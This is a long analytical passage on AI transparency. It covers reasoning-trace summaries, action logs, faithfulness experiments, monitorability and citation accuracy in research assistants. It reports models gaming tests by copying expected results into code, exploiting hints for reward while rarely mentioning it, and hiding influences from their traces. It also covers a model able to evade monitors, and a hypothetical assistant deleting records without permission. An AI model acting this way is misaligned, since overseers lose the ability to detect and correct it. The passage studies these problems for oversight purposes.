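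Raw traces can be long and confusing, as the blog post points out. They may also be unfaithful. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that nine open-weight models had often settled on an answer well before their written reasoning reached it. But a deployer with the full text can at least test how much it reveals about the model's reasoning.

### How a trace becomes a summary

Suppose the handler asks the assistant whether the policy covers the kitchen floor. The model writes roughly 900 words of reasoning. It notes that clause 4.2 excludes gradual seepage and that the plumber didn't say when the leak began, so it considers treating the leak as sudden. It then reads a letter about a musty smell in March. The letter has a different customer number, which the model assumes is a typing error. It also notes that it hasn't seen the list of add-ons. It concludes that the damage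 was gradual.

The provider's software passes the trace to a summariser. At Anthropic, as of November 2026, the summariser is a separate model, and the reasoning model never receives the summary. Summaries can start to arrive while the reasoning model is still working, so the summariser may condense an early passage before it is clear whether the reasoning model will abandon that line of thought. The handler then reads: "The customer reported a musty smell in March, so the damage was gradual. Clause 4.2 excludes gradual seepage."

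The summary is a fair account of the main argument, but it omits the two facts that would have made her stop: the mismatched customer number and the missing list of add-ons. Doubts and abandoned alternatives are easy to cut because the conclusion doesn't depend on them. The summary also presents a guess as fact, since "the customer reported" leaves out the possibility that the letter was someone else's.

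A handler who sees only the summary can't tell whether a missing fact was dropped from the trace or was never in it. Suppose misfiled letters cause 100 wrong refusals, and the mismatched number appears in 80 of the traces and 60 of their summaries. If she read everything perfectly, she could catch 60 of the errors from the summaries or 80 from the full traces. She would miss the other 20 either way.

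The companies' own examples show how much summaries vary in usefulness. Anthropic's documentation includes a summary of reasoning about the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It sets out the divisions (1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, and so on), which anyone can check by hand. OpenAI's June example summarises the reasoning behind the answer "The capital of France is Paris". It describes the fact as well known and mentions perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm, which the answer doesn't do, but it contains nothing that would help a reader check whether the answer is true.

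Anthropic claims that its summaries preserve the key ideas in the model's reasoning. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a dedicated test of that claim, or of OpenAI's or Google's summaries. In June 2025 the Social Science Research Council wrote that no tools existed for assessing how faithfully summaries represent the full text. A deployer therefore doesn't know how often the summaries misrepresent the reasoning, even if it knows how often the answers are wrong.

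### Why providers withhold traces

Providers worry that competitors will copy their models. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on text produced by another. Reasoning traces are especially useful for this because they contain the steps as well as the result. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, as of 1 December 2026, describes illicit distillation on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts. It argues that the copies can gain abilities they would otherwise lack, but without the original models' safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. The Social Science Research Council reports that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to create R1, and lists protecting a competitive advantage among OpenAI's main reasons for hiding traces.

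The risk of distillation is a good reason not to give full traces to anyone who can open an account. It is a weaker reason when the customer is a hospital that the provider has identified and can sue. A distiller also wouldn't gain much from traces about one insurer's kitchen claims, but a provider with a million customers can't easily judge each request for access on its merits.

Unfiltered reasoning may also contain unsafe or private material. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, an undated guide that discusses the o3 and o4-mini models, states that users see only summaries of the reasoning "for safety". The Social Science Research Council explains that an unmoderated trace could include unsafe material. Anthropic adds that encryption protects any private information in the reasoning if somebody shares or leaks a transcript. On several recent models,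 only the account that produced the encrypted reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it in a later request. But most of the information in a claims trace comes from a file the insurer already holds, and encryption hides the trace from the insurer's own staff too.

The third argument is that if the public could read every trace, the provider would have a strong incentive to train the model to write more acceptable ones, because an embarrassing trace might end up in the newspapers. The model might then learn to leave a bad plan out of its trace while still carrying it out. The Social Science Research Council reports that OpenAI feared this, because suppressing "bad thoughts" would defeat the purpose of monitoring them. In September 2026 OpenAI still called preserving its ability to monitor models through their traces a core research goal.

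This is the most interesting of the three arguments because it suggests that hiding traces from customers could make the traces more useful to the provider's safety staff. But it is a better argument for showing summaries than for showing nothing. A provider can train the summariser to write polite summaries without changing how the main model reasons, as long as it doesn't use the summaries to train that model. The argument also depends on the provider not tidying up the traces for other reasons, and customers who never see the traces can't check whether it has.

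### What deployers want them for

The most practical use is debugging. When the assistant refuses a valid claim, the insurer's developers want to know whether to fix the filing system, the instructions to the model or the policy database. The line about a typing error would point them to the filing system in seconds. Google advises developers to analyse summaries to understand failures and improve their instructions. Developers with no trace can still run ablation tests on the claim file, as the builder did with Amina's CV, but this takes longer.

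An auditor who examines the refusal two years later has a harder time. The assistant may run on a newer model by then and might answer the same request differently. If the insurer saved the summary, the auditor can read it but can't tell how accurate it is. If the insurer saved only the encrypted reasoning, she needs the provider's help to read it.

The insurer may also have to give reasons to the homeowner, a regulator or a court. Since a trace may be unfaithful, the clause and the facts are still the better reasons if a handler has checked them. The insurer could have the assistant list the clause, the facts and any documents it lacked in every answer. The list might be wrong, but the handler could compare it with the file. (Asking the model to copy its internal reasoning into the answer is less promising, since Anthropic warns that several of its newer models might refuse.)

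Deployers also have a fair complaint about billing. In OpenAI's example, 86% of the billed text is hidden, and few businesses would accept an invoice like that. But reading the hidden text wouldn't settle whether the model needed 1,024 tokens of reasoning or would have done as well with 300. The insurer can test that by reducing the amount of reasoning and checking whether the answers get worse.

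### Recording what the system did

Many assistants search databases, update records and send messages through *tools*, which are functions that other software runs for the model. To use a tool that the insurer's own software runs, the model produces a call, which names the tool and gives the inputs. The insurer's software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model continues with the result as part of its input. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as of 25 November 2026, confirms that the customer's application runs such tools, and describes how the application returns a delayed result under the identifier of the original call.

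The insurer can therefore keep an *action log* of the calls, inputs and results without asking the provider for anything. Suppose the claim belongs to customer 5071, whose policy is the 2025 edition, and the log contains these entries:

| Call | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch policy | Policy 88213, 2023 edition | 41 pages |
| Search letters | "leak", "damp", "smell" | One letter, from customer 5017 |
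| Save draft | Refusal under clause 4.2 | Saved for the handler |

The handler can see that the letter came from another customer and that the assistant never looked up the add-ons, both of which the summary dropped. She can also see that the assistant fetched an outdated edition of the policy, which the model never mentioned even in its trace. The missing lookup is especially useful to see because a citation shows only what the assistant used. If the add-ons are available only through the lookup tool, the absence of a call proves that the assistant didn't have them.

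She can also check the log against other records. The letter database may have its own record of the search, the draft is either in the system or not, and anyone can run the same search again. There is no similar check for a line in a trace such as "this is probably a typing error". The insurer could look up whether it was a typing error, but not whether that thought affected the answer.

The log doesn't show how the model used the results. If the assistant had fetched the right documents but overlooked the fourteen-day limit in clause 4.2, every entry would still look fine. A system that answers entirely from text supplied with the question may make no tool calls. If a tool runs on the provider's computers, as some web search tools do, the insurer depends on the provider's account of what happened.

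Some Claude models can write short progress updates between tool calls, which are meant for the person watching and are not part of the reasoning. In Anthropic's example from November 2026, the model writes that it has found the cause of a login failure and is about to edit a particular file. The next log entry shows whether it made the edit. These updates, too, reach customers as summaries, and the models write fewer of them during long chains of tool calls, when a supervisor might want them most.

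### Arrangements in between

A provider can read the traces on the deployer's behalf. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, as of 3 September 2026, describes a system that reviews a model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model has misinterpreted its instructions, for example when handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. The system can send the customer an alert and, for some types of request, stop the conversation. Because the review runs alongside the work, an action may be complete before the alert arrives.

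This lets customers benefit from traces they can't see, but they learn very little about any one case. The reason given with an alert at most describes a category, and it can be missing. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and that the alerts are not a complete audit history. When OpenAI stops a customer's requests, it tells the customer to preserve the identifiers, the tool calls and their own records, and to compare the agent's actions with the intended work. Customers therefore still depend on the action log to investigate.

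A provider could give full traces to selected customers under a contract. Anthropic made such an offer in October 2025, and as of 5 January 2026, AWS's documentation, *Extended thinking*, directed customers who wanted full traces from Claude 4 models to their account team. According to Anthropic's November documentation, no display setting returns the raw text, and it is unclear whether the company's sales team still makes exceptions. Contracts deal fairly well with distillation, because the provider knows who has the traces and can prohibit training on them. But they mostly help customers large enough to negotiate, and a confidentiality clause could stop an insurer from showing a trace to the homeowner it concerns.

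The Social Science Research Council proposes graduated access instead. Businesses using AI in critical applications would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators would get decision processes they can audit. Giving access only to auditors would reduce the risk of copying much further, and it resembles the Court of Justice's solution for trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An insurer could store the encrypted reasoning for each refusal, and the provider could decrypt a sample when an auditor asked. The provider would have to keep old reasoning readable for years, and the arrangement wouldn't help the handler, who has to decide about the kitchen today.

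She would benefit more from summaries whose accuracy is known. An independent auditor could take 500 claim files, plant a letter from another customer in each, and run them through the assistant. If the model notices the mismatch in 300 traces and the summaries mention it in 270 of those cases, the summaries have preserved 90% of the warnings, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The auditor should also count the statements in the summaries that have no basis in the traces, since an invented reason could mislead the handler more than a missing one.

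The provider would have to show the traces only to the auditor, so the test would be largely compatible with all three of its reasons for secrecy. But the result would apply only to the summariser the auditor tested. AWS warned in January 2026 that the summariser's instructions could change, so the provider would have to tell customers about each change and repeat the test. Otherwise the insurer might rely on the 90% figure long after it stopped being true.

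## Experiments on whether written reasoning shows what produced the answer

A summary can't be more faithful than the trace it summarizes. If the assistant refused the kitchen claim because of something missing from the trace, the full 900-word trace would mislead the handler just as the summary would. She can't detect this by reading, because a false account of how an answer was produced can be as orderly as a true one. Researchers therefore change part of the question or the trace and observe what happens to the answer.

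### Planting a hint

In the hint test, a researcher asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

If 40 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option when the hint is added, and 10 of those 40 traces mention the hint, the disclosure rate is 10/40, or 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, since nothing suggests that the hint changed those answers. If 4 of the 40 answers would have switched to that option by chance even without the hint, the hint caused only 36 switches, and the rate could be as high as 10/36, or 28%.

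An insurer could adapt the test by adding a senior colleague's opinion, "not covered", to 200 old claim files. With a closed model, it could search only summaries of the reasoning.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that planted biases, such as an answer attributed to an authority, could steer models whose written reasoning never mentioned them. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) traces the method to this work. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning disclosed the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

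Young repeated the exercise with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, from general knowledge to graduate-level science. In 10,276 cases a written hint changed the answer to the hinted option, and 69.7% of those traces disclosed it. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do consistently better. The type of hint mattered a good deal. (The sixth type only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, so there was no text for a trace to mention.)

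| Hint | Disclosed, strict count | Disclosed, loose count |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question label this as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

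For the strict count, another language model judged whether the trace depended on the hint. For the loose count, certain keywords were enough to count as disclosure, and a panel of three models judged only the remaining traces. A trace that mentions the professor's view, says the model will check it and then gives independent-sounding reasons to agree would pass the keyword search but could fail the strict test. The strict count is closer to what "faithful" means. The loose count may matter more to a claims handler, because any mention of the senior colleague's opinion would give her a reason to discount it.

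The ranking of the models is only partly stable across the two counts, although Young considers it stable. Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh on the strict count and first on the loose one, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% on Young's strict count, nearly twice its 2025 figure, perhaps because the new hints were more explicit. If a deployer chooses a model by its published disclosure rate, the choice could easily depend on which scoring method was used.

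The results show more clearly that deployers that see only the answer will often miss signs of the hint. A keyword search found such signs in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, though a model told to pick one of four options may answer too briefly to mention anything else.

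Some low scores on the hint test may be unfair because, as Young acknowledges, a trace might reflect a hint's influence without naming it. The test also misses any influence that nobody thought to plant, and its quiz questions are very different from a claim file that includes a plumber's report.

### Removing steps

Other researchers edit the reasoning instead of the question. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, asked 16 models to think step by step, then deleted one sentence at a time and asked for the answer again. They also supplied each step without the others. *Necessity* is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and *sufficiency* is the share that restore the original answer when supplied alone. Their overall score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency). If a model's reasoning has five steps, two of which change the answer when deleted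 and one of which restores it alone, the score is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

Many scores were close to zero. Claude Opus 4.6-R answered 93% of 486 medical questions correctly, but deleting a step changed its answer less than 2% of the time. When GPT-5.4 classified reviews as positive or negative, deleting a step changed its answer 0.1% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call such steps decorative. They use "scaffolding" for a different pattern, in which writing steps helps but no particular step does. Kimi-K2.5 got 96% of school maths problems right with written steps and 2% without them, but deleting any one step almost never changed its answer.

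The method suits deployers because it works on closed models and costs only a dollar or two per model and task. However, a low score doesn't prove that the model ignored its reasoning, because the model still has the question and can work out the missing step again. If someone deletes "the leak lasted three weeks" from the kitchen reasoning but the plumber's report still gives the dates, the answer should stay the same.

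Basu and Chakraborty's mathematical argument against this kind of redundancy misreads an inequality. They argue that if a model has *k* independent routes to an answer, necessity can be at most 1/*k*. They conclude that a necessity of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd for a short review. The inequality actually implies *at most* 1,000 routes, and two are enough to make every single deletion harmless. The low scores therefore show that no single step was essential, but not that the reasoning as a whole played no part in producing the answer.

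Some high scores look doubtful too. OpenAI's o4-mini got the best result for reviews, with 88% necessity and 1.6% sufficiency. The model could still see the review and had only two answers to choose from, so even guessing should have restored the original answer about half the time. More likely, it often returned no usable answer to the shortened prompts. Kimi's 2% without written steps may have a similar cause, since Kimi also scored between 0% and 3% on the two-way review task. Basu and Chakraborty had already corrected one fault in how their software extracted answers, which cut Claude's necessity on news topics from 73% to 3.5%. Such faults would normally make necessity too high, so they don't explain the low scores.

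GPT-OSS-120B shows how far apart the two kinds of test can be. It had the second-highest disclosure rate on Young's strict count, at 84.9%, but deleting a step changed its answer on reviews only 0.3% of the time. These results are compatible. A trace can truthfully mention an influence even if the model would have given the same answer without that sentence. (They also count against Basu and Chakraborty's suggestion that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, is what makes steps matter. Young lists GPT-OSS-120B as trained that way.)

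A cruder test removes all the reasoning at once. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) compared four models' answers to 100 school maths problems with and without reasoning. The answers differed 54% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5, and Mehta counts only these cases as faithful. That seems harsh, since someone who knows that 12 × 12 is 144 can still write out correct working. Claude's score also rose from 27% to 89% when Mehta collected five reasoning traces per problem instead of one. The test scores each trace separately, so collecting more should barely change the average, and such a large increase suggests a fault in the measurement.

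### Looking for a route around the trace

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) wanted a measure that doesn't require a new trick for every task. They ask whether the information that determines the answer passes through the trace or goes straight from the prompt to the answer. A faithful trace must meet three conditions: the whole trace makes the answer predictable, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the trace is known, and changing the trace changes the answer.

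One of their measures for the second condition hides the prompt when the model answers, leaving only the trace. In the kitchen case, the probability of "not covered" might be 90% with the file and the trace but 50% with the trace alone. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Zero would mean hiding the file made no difference. A value well above zero suggests that something in the file affected the answer without appearing in the trace. Another measure uses feature attribution to compare the prompt's influence on the answer with the trace's. A builder with open weights could apply feature attribution to Amina's CV.

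Jia and colleagues tested the measures by comparing two open-weight models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Judges found that 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged the hint's influence, compared with 54.3% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's. Several measures correctly rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but one measure of necessity ranked the models in the wrong order. A useless measure would rank two models correctly half the time, so this test is weak evidence that the other measures work. Jia and colleagues' preferred measures also require access to the model's parameters.

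Their training experiments may matter more in the long run. In one, they trained a small model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to follow the hints but seldom mentioned them. When they changed training so that only the text of the trace directly shaped what the model learned, its traces mentioned the hints much more often. In another task, models had to repair faulty programs and learned to cheat by copying the expected test results into the code. The altered training didn't stop the cheating but made it far more visible in the traces. A provider can apparently make traces more or less informative through choices that its customers never see.

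### Judging which steps matter

A handler with a long trace has to decide which lines to check. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether a step's wording shows how much the step mattered. They restarted a model 50 times from each point in a trace and counted how often it reached the same final answer. A step's *advantage* is the change in that frequency from before the step to after it.

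In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to look for a mistake, in sentences that look about equally important on the page. The general check of the problem's setup changed nothing, but the later check of one point's coordinates raised the probability of the model's final answer from about 52% (26 of 50 restarts) to 94% (47 of 50).

In the main test set, only 1.8% of steps changed the probability by more than ten percentage points with reasonable certainty. Du and colleagues asked language models to identify these steps, and the best model did better than chance but reached only about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the data. Models trained for the task did better on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, where 55% to 60% of the steps they rated most important were consequential, compared with 8% to 16% for reasoning that ended in a correct answer.

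This would help the handler find errors if she already knew which answers were wrong. Du and colleagues point out that the higher figure may also be partly spurious, because the decisive step in a wrong response is often the last one, where the model states its answer. The judges were language models rather than people and the traces were about mathematics, so a handler reading about a kitchen might do better or worse.

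A step with no advantage can still be part of a sound argument. If a model would calculate 3 × 4 correctly every time, writing "12" doesn't change the probability of the final answer, even though the answer depends on it. A step has advantage only if it changes that probability, and an easy problem may have no such steps.

Du and colleagues also used their measure to test the effect of a hint. They gave a small model 100 everyday moral disputes in which most people thought the author was in the wrong, with and without a hint that the author wasn't. The hint raised the share of responses siding with the author from 37% to 95%, and the share with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. In most cases the hint seems to have determined the answer before the reasoning began, so even a trace that mentioned the hint might have contained little else that affected the answer.

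### When the model needs its working

There is more reason to trust traces when a model can't solve the task without writing things down. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each new word, so a long problem may force it to put intermediate results into the text and read them back. Du and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, as evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Their own results fit this, since responses to competition mathematics almost always contained a consequential step and responses to school problems did so less often.

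Basu and Chakraborty found a similar effect when they wrote reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting in a beautiful story. Necessity rose from 3% on reviews with one clear signal to 35% on the conflicting ones for Claude, from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. But on chains of three or four sums, where written working ought to matter most, necessity for Claude was only 7%. Claude could probably do sums that short without writing them down. The need for a trace therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and a more capable model may need one less often.

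For the insurer, a trace is more likely to show the real calculation when the assistant totals 40 damaged items with different depreciation rates than when it decides whether one clause applies. Even then, the trace may leave out other influences. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles with hints and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

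Faithful reasoning can still be wrong. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compared the earlier steps that a model relied on with those that logically supported its next step. Mismatches were consistently associated with uncertainty about the answer, but only weakly or inconsistently with whether the answer was right. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a refusal is correct. But if the model misread the policy, a faithful trace should let the handler find the misreading.

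### Explaining one answer and catching misconduct

A trace that often leaves things out is a poor explanation of any one answer, but it may still help someone look for misconduct across many answers. Young cites Baker and colleagues' view that traces can be highly informative for monitoring even when unfaithful.

If an assistant deletes claim records without permission 20 times, and each trace has a 25% chance of revealing the deletion, a handler who reads one trace will probably see nothing wrong. A monitor that reads all 20 has a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.75²⁰) of finding at least one admission, assuming the chances are independent. One admission is enough to start an investigation, and investigators could then use the action log to find the other deletions.

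This result depends heavily on the assumption that disclosure in one trace is independent of disclosure in the others. If training has taught the model never to write about deletions, reading 20 traces is no better than reading one. Disclosure can also be much lower than 25%. In the 2025 Anthropic study, as Young reports it, models that learned to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. At 2%, the monitor's chance of finding an admission in 20 traces falls to 33%.

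If the insurer's monitor wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 harmless traces, someone has to investigate 100 false alarms. Investigating them may be worthwhile when the danger is mass deletion of records, but it doesn't help a homeowner who wants to know why the insurer refused one claim.

Monitoring may be getting harder. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Monitorability is how well someone can detect misbehaviour from the trace. OpenAI also concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but it based this mostly on tests that instructed the model to do so. It found no evidence of reasoning concealed inside innocent-looking text, and suggested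 that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That suggestion fits the evidence that traces contain more when the model needs them.

OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall to violate safety and security restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But a model can misbehave less often and still be harder to catch when it does. For a deployer that relies on the provider's monitoring, the absence of an alert is weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong than it was with the older model.

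Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more work before it writes anything. Their main concern was that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning from its text. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. The experts were making a prediction about future models and didn't claim that the design necessarily explained Astra's own results.

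### Reading the model's internal state

If the written reasoning leaves out what matters, a researcher with access to the model can examine its internal calculations. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens for this purpose in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. The lens finds internal patterns that make a model ready to produce particular words, whether or not it goes on to write them. Gurnee and colleagues call these patterns the J-space and found that models use it to carry the intermediate steps of reasoning they don't write down.

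In Anthropic's example, once the pattern for "France" is active in Claude, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The patterns also affect what Claude does. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities.

In the kitchen case, the lens might show that "fraud" was active while the model wrote only about seepage. That would be a valuable warning that no summary or trace could have given. But the handler still wouldn't know whether the idea of fraud changed the answer. She could test this by removing whatever in the file had prompted the idea and running the claim again. If the lens didn't show "fraud", the idea could still have influenced the answer, since the J-space, as Anthropic notes, isn't involved in most of what a model does, including recalling simple facts.

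Some deployers could use the method now. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, so people outside Anthropic can do this kind of work. An insurer running an open-weight model would still need specialists to apply the lens, and someone would have to test whether its readings helped staff find wrong refusals. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that anyone had done this in a working business.

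Customers of closed models can't use the lens themselves, because they have no access to the internal numbers it needs. No provider appeared to offer such readings as a service. If one did, the insurer couldn't repeat the measurement and would have to trust the provider's account of the model's internal state, much as it now trusts the summary.

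## Research reports with citations

A customer who can't see inside a closed model can still check its citations, just as the claims handler could check clause 4.2 by reading the policy. Research assistants built on language models, often sold as "deep research", rely on customers being able to do this. They search the web and return a long report with a link after most claims.

Suppose the insurer is thinking of giving its customers free leak sensors, which sound an alarm when they get wet. A manager asks a research assistant whether the sensors reduce water-damage claims. The assistant produces a report with 40 citations and recommends a sensor for every customer.

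### How the assistant writes the report

An assistant of this kind usually has several *agents*, each a language model with its own instructions and tools. Anthropic describes its Research system as a lead agent that delegates to subagents working in parallel. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, found similar roles in three open-source systems. Researcher agents send queries to a search engine, and a searcher condenses the pages the engine returns. The researchers then turn the results into notes with citations, which an orchestrator assembles into a report.

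Each step can introduce errors, and Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone. A query about the "benefits of leak sensors" will mostly return pages about benefits. The searcher might read that claims fell by 30% in homes with sensors and automatic shut-off valves, and leave out the valves. The researcher might attach the figure to the wrong page. The orchestrator, which may never see the original page, might then write that sensors cut claims by 30% and drop the link.

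Systems also differ in when they add citations. Some write each citation along with its sentence. In Anthropic's system, according to ZenML, a separate agent adds the citations after the research is finished. That agent looks for pages that fit the finished sentences, and those may not be the pages the sentences came from.

### Four questions about a citation

When the manager opens the link attached to the 30% figure, she can check whether the link works, whether the page is relevant, and whether it supports the claim. She can't tell from the page whether the assistant drew the claim from it. That is a question about faithfulness, because the answer depends on what happened inside the system.

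A page can be real and relevant without supporting the claim. Infobae's *Las cuatro grandes consultoras cobran por enseñar a usar la IA* (2026) describes a KPMG study that cited a 2019 press release from the railway company JR East as evidence that the company used AI agents to recommend trips. The press release existed but didn't mention AI. (The finding comes from GPTZero, a company whose business is detecting AI-written text.)

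Researchers usually measure support in two ways. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to. *Citation recall* is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by their cited sources. Suppose the sensor report makes 50 claims that need a citation. If 40 of them have one citation each, and 32 of those citations support their claims, precision is 80% (32/40) and recall is 64% (32/50). An assistant that cites only its safest claims could have high precision but would have low recall.

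Some researchers use the same words differently. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) compares the sources a system cited with a list of those it should have cited. A recall of 40% in that study means the system cited 40% of the listed sources, whether or not they supported its claims.

### Working links and unsupported claims

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PwC, another large consultancy, tested 14 models as research assistants. Their software extracted each cited sentence, fetched the linked page and marked the pair pass or fail on three measures. Link Works measured whether the page opened. For Relevant Content, a language model judged whether the page covered the same topic as the sentence. For Fact Check, it judged whether the page supported the sentence's specific facts, numbers and dates. A claim failed this check if the page contradicted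 it, didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain.

| Model | Produced a cited report | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 100% | 97% | 92% | 54% |
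| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 52% |
| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

With any of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the manager would nearly always find a working link, and usually a page on the right topic. But the page would support the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2. Most of these models now have successors, so the table is a better guide to the gap between the columns than to what a customer would get today.

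The name "Fact Check" is a little misleading, because a claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't mention it. The method may also exaggerate the problem, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A citation that supports its own sentence can therefore still fail for several others. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but they don't report how often it was wrong. They describe a set of 130 research questions, but each model may have answered only 30 questions, because the rates in the table's second column all match whole numbers out of 30 and several don't match any whole number out of 130.

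In a second experiment, the researchers varied the maximum number of tool calls, which limited how deeply the assistant could search. GPT-5.4's Fact Check score fell from 79% with 2 calls to 46% with 10 and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell less, from 80% to 74% and then 58%. The average drop between 2 and 150 calls was 42 percentage points. The scores for working links and relevance stayed above 92% at every depth, so a reader who checked only those two things would have missed the drop.

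Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had too much information to combine accurately. That is plausible, but a longer search may also lead a model to make more specific claims, which are harder to support. The starting scores may also rest on few citations (GPT-5.4's 79% could be 11 out of 14). In any case, the manager shouldn't take a long list of sources as a sign of accuracy.

Reading more of each source may help, though. Chaganti gave a small model on a laptop 63 research tasks and varied how much of each source it could read. Raising the limit from 400 to 1,500 characters increased the share of cited claims with support from 45% to 58%. The two experiments used very different systems, but together they suggest that an assistant may do better to read a few sources thoroughly than to skim many.

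### Tracing an error to an agent

To find out which agent causes a bad citation, Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received. They sorted the mistakes into four types. An agent can state something its material doesn't support (which they call a hallucination), rely on material that had no citation, drop a citation it should have passed on, or keep only some of the citations a claim needs.

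They applied the method to 20 research tasks on each of three systems.

| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Low recall can result from different kinds of error. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes by a code that means nothing to a reader, so a claim could be well founded but impossible to check, and the manager would waste time on it. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source, which could lead her to make a bad decision.

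One error in AI-Q began when a search tool summarized pages about a new United States Space Force office. The tool added that the office would share tracking data with civilian users, which was not in any of the pages. A researcher agent repeated this claim and attached links to real articles. The orchestrator condensed it into a cautious sentence about "plans to integrate tracking data" and kept the links. Both agents had accurately reported the material they were given, but the reader got a false claim with relevant, working citations.

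Agents that condensed one page at a time made the fewest mistakes, in 1% to 15% of the sampled outputs. AI-Q's researcher, which combined several pages, made mistakes in 71%. The method may partly explain the orchestrator's large share of the final errors, because it works backwards from the report and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. If a researcher had already got the same sentence wrong, the method still attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

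Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple changes to AI-Q. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall from 64.5% to 69.6% on a larger set of 50 tasks. Giving it extracts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes raised recall to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The gains in recall are only slightly larger than the standard errors of about 4 points, so they are promising but uncertain. Finding such fixes also requires a record of what passed between the agents, which a customer who receives only the finished report doesn't have.

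### Did the assistant use the page?

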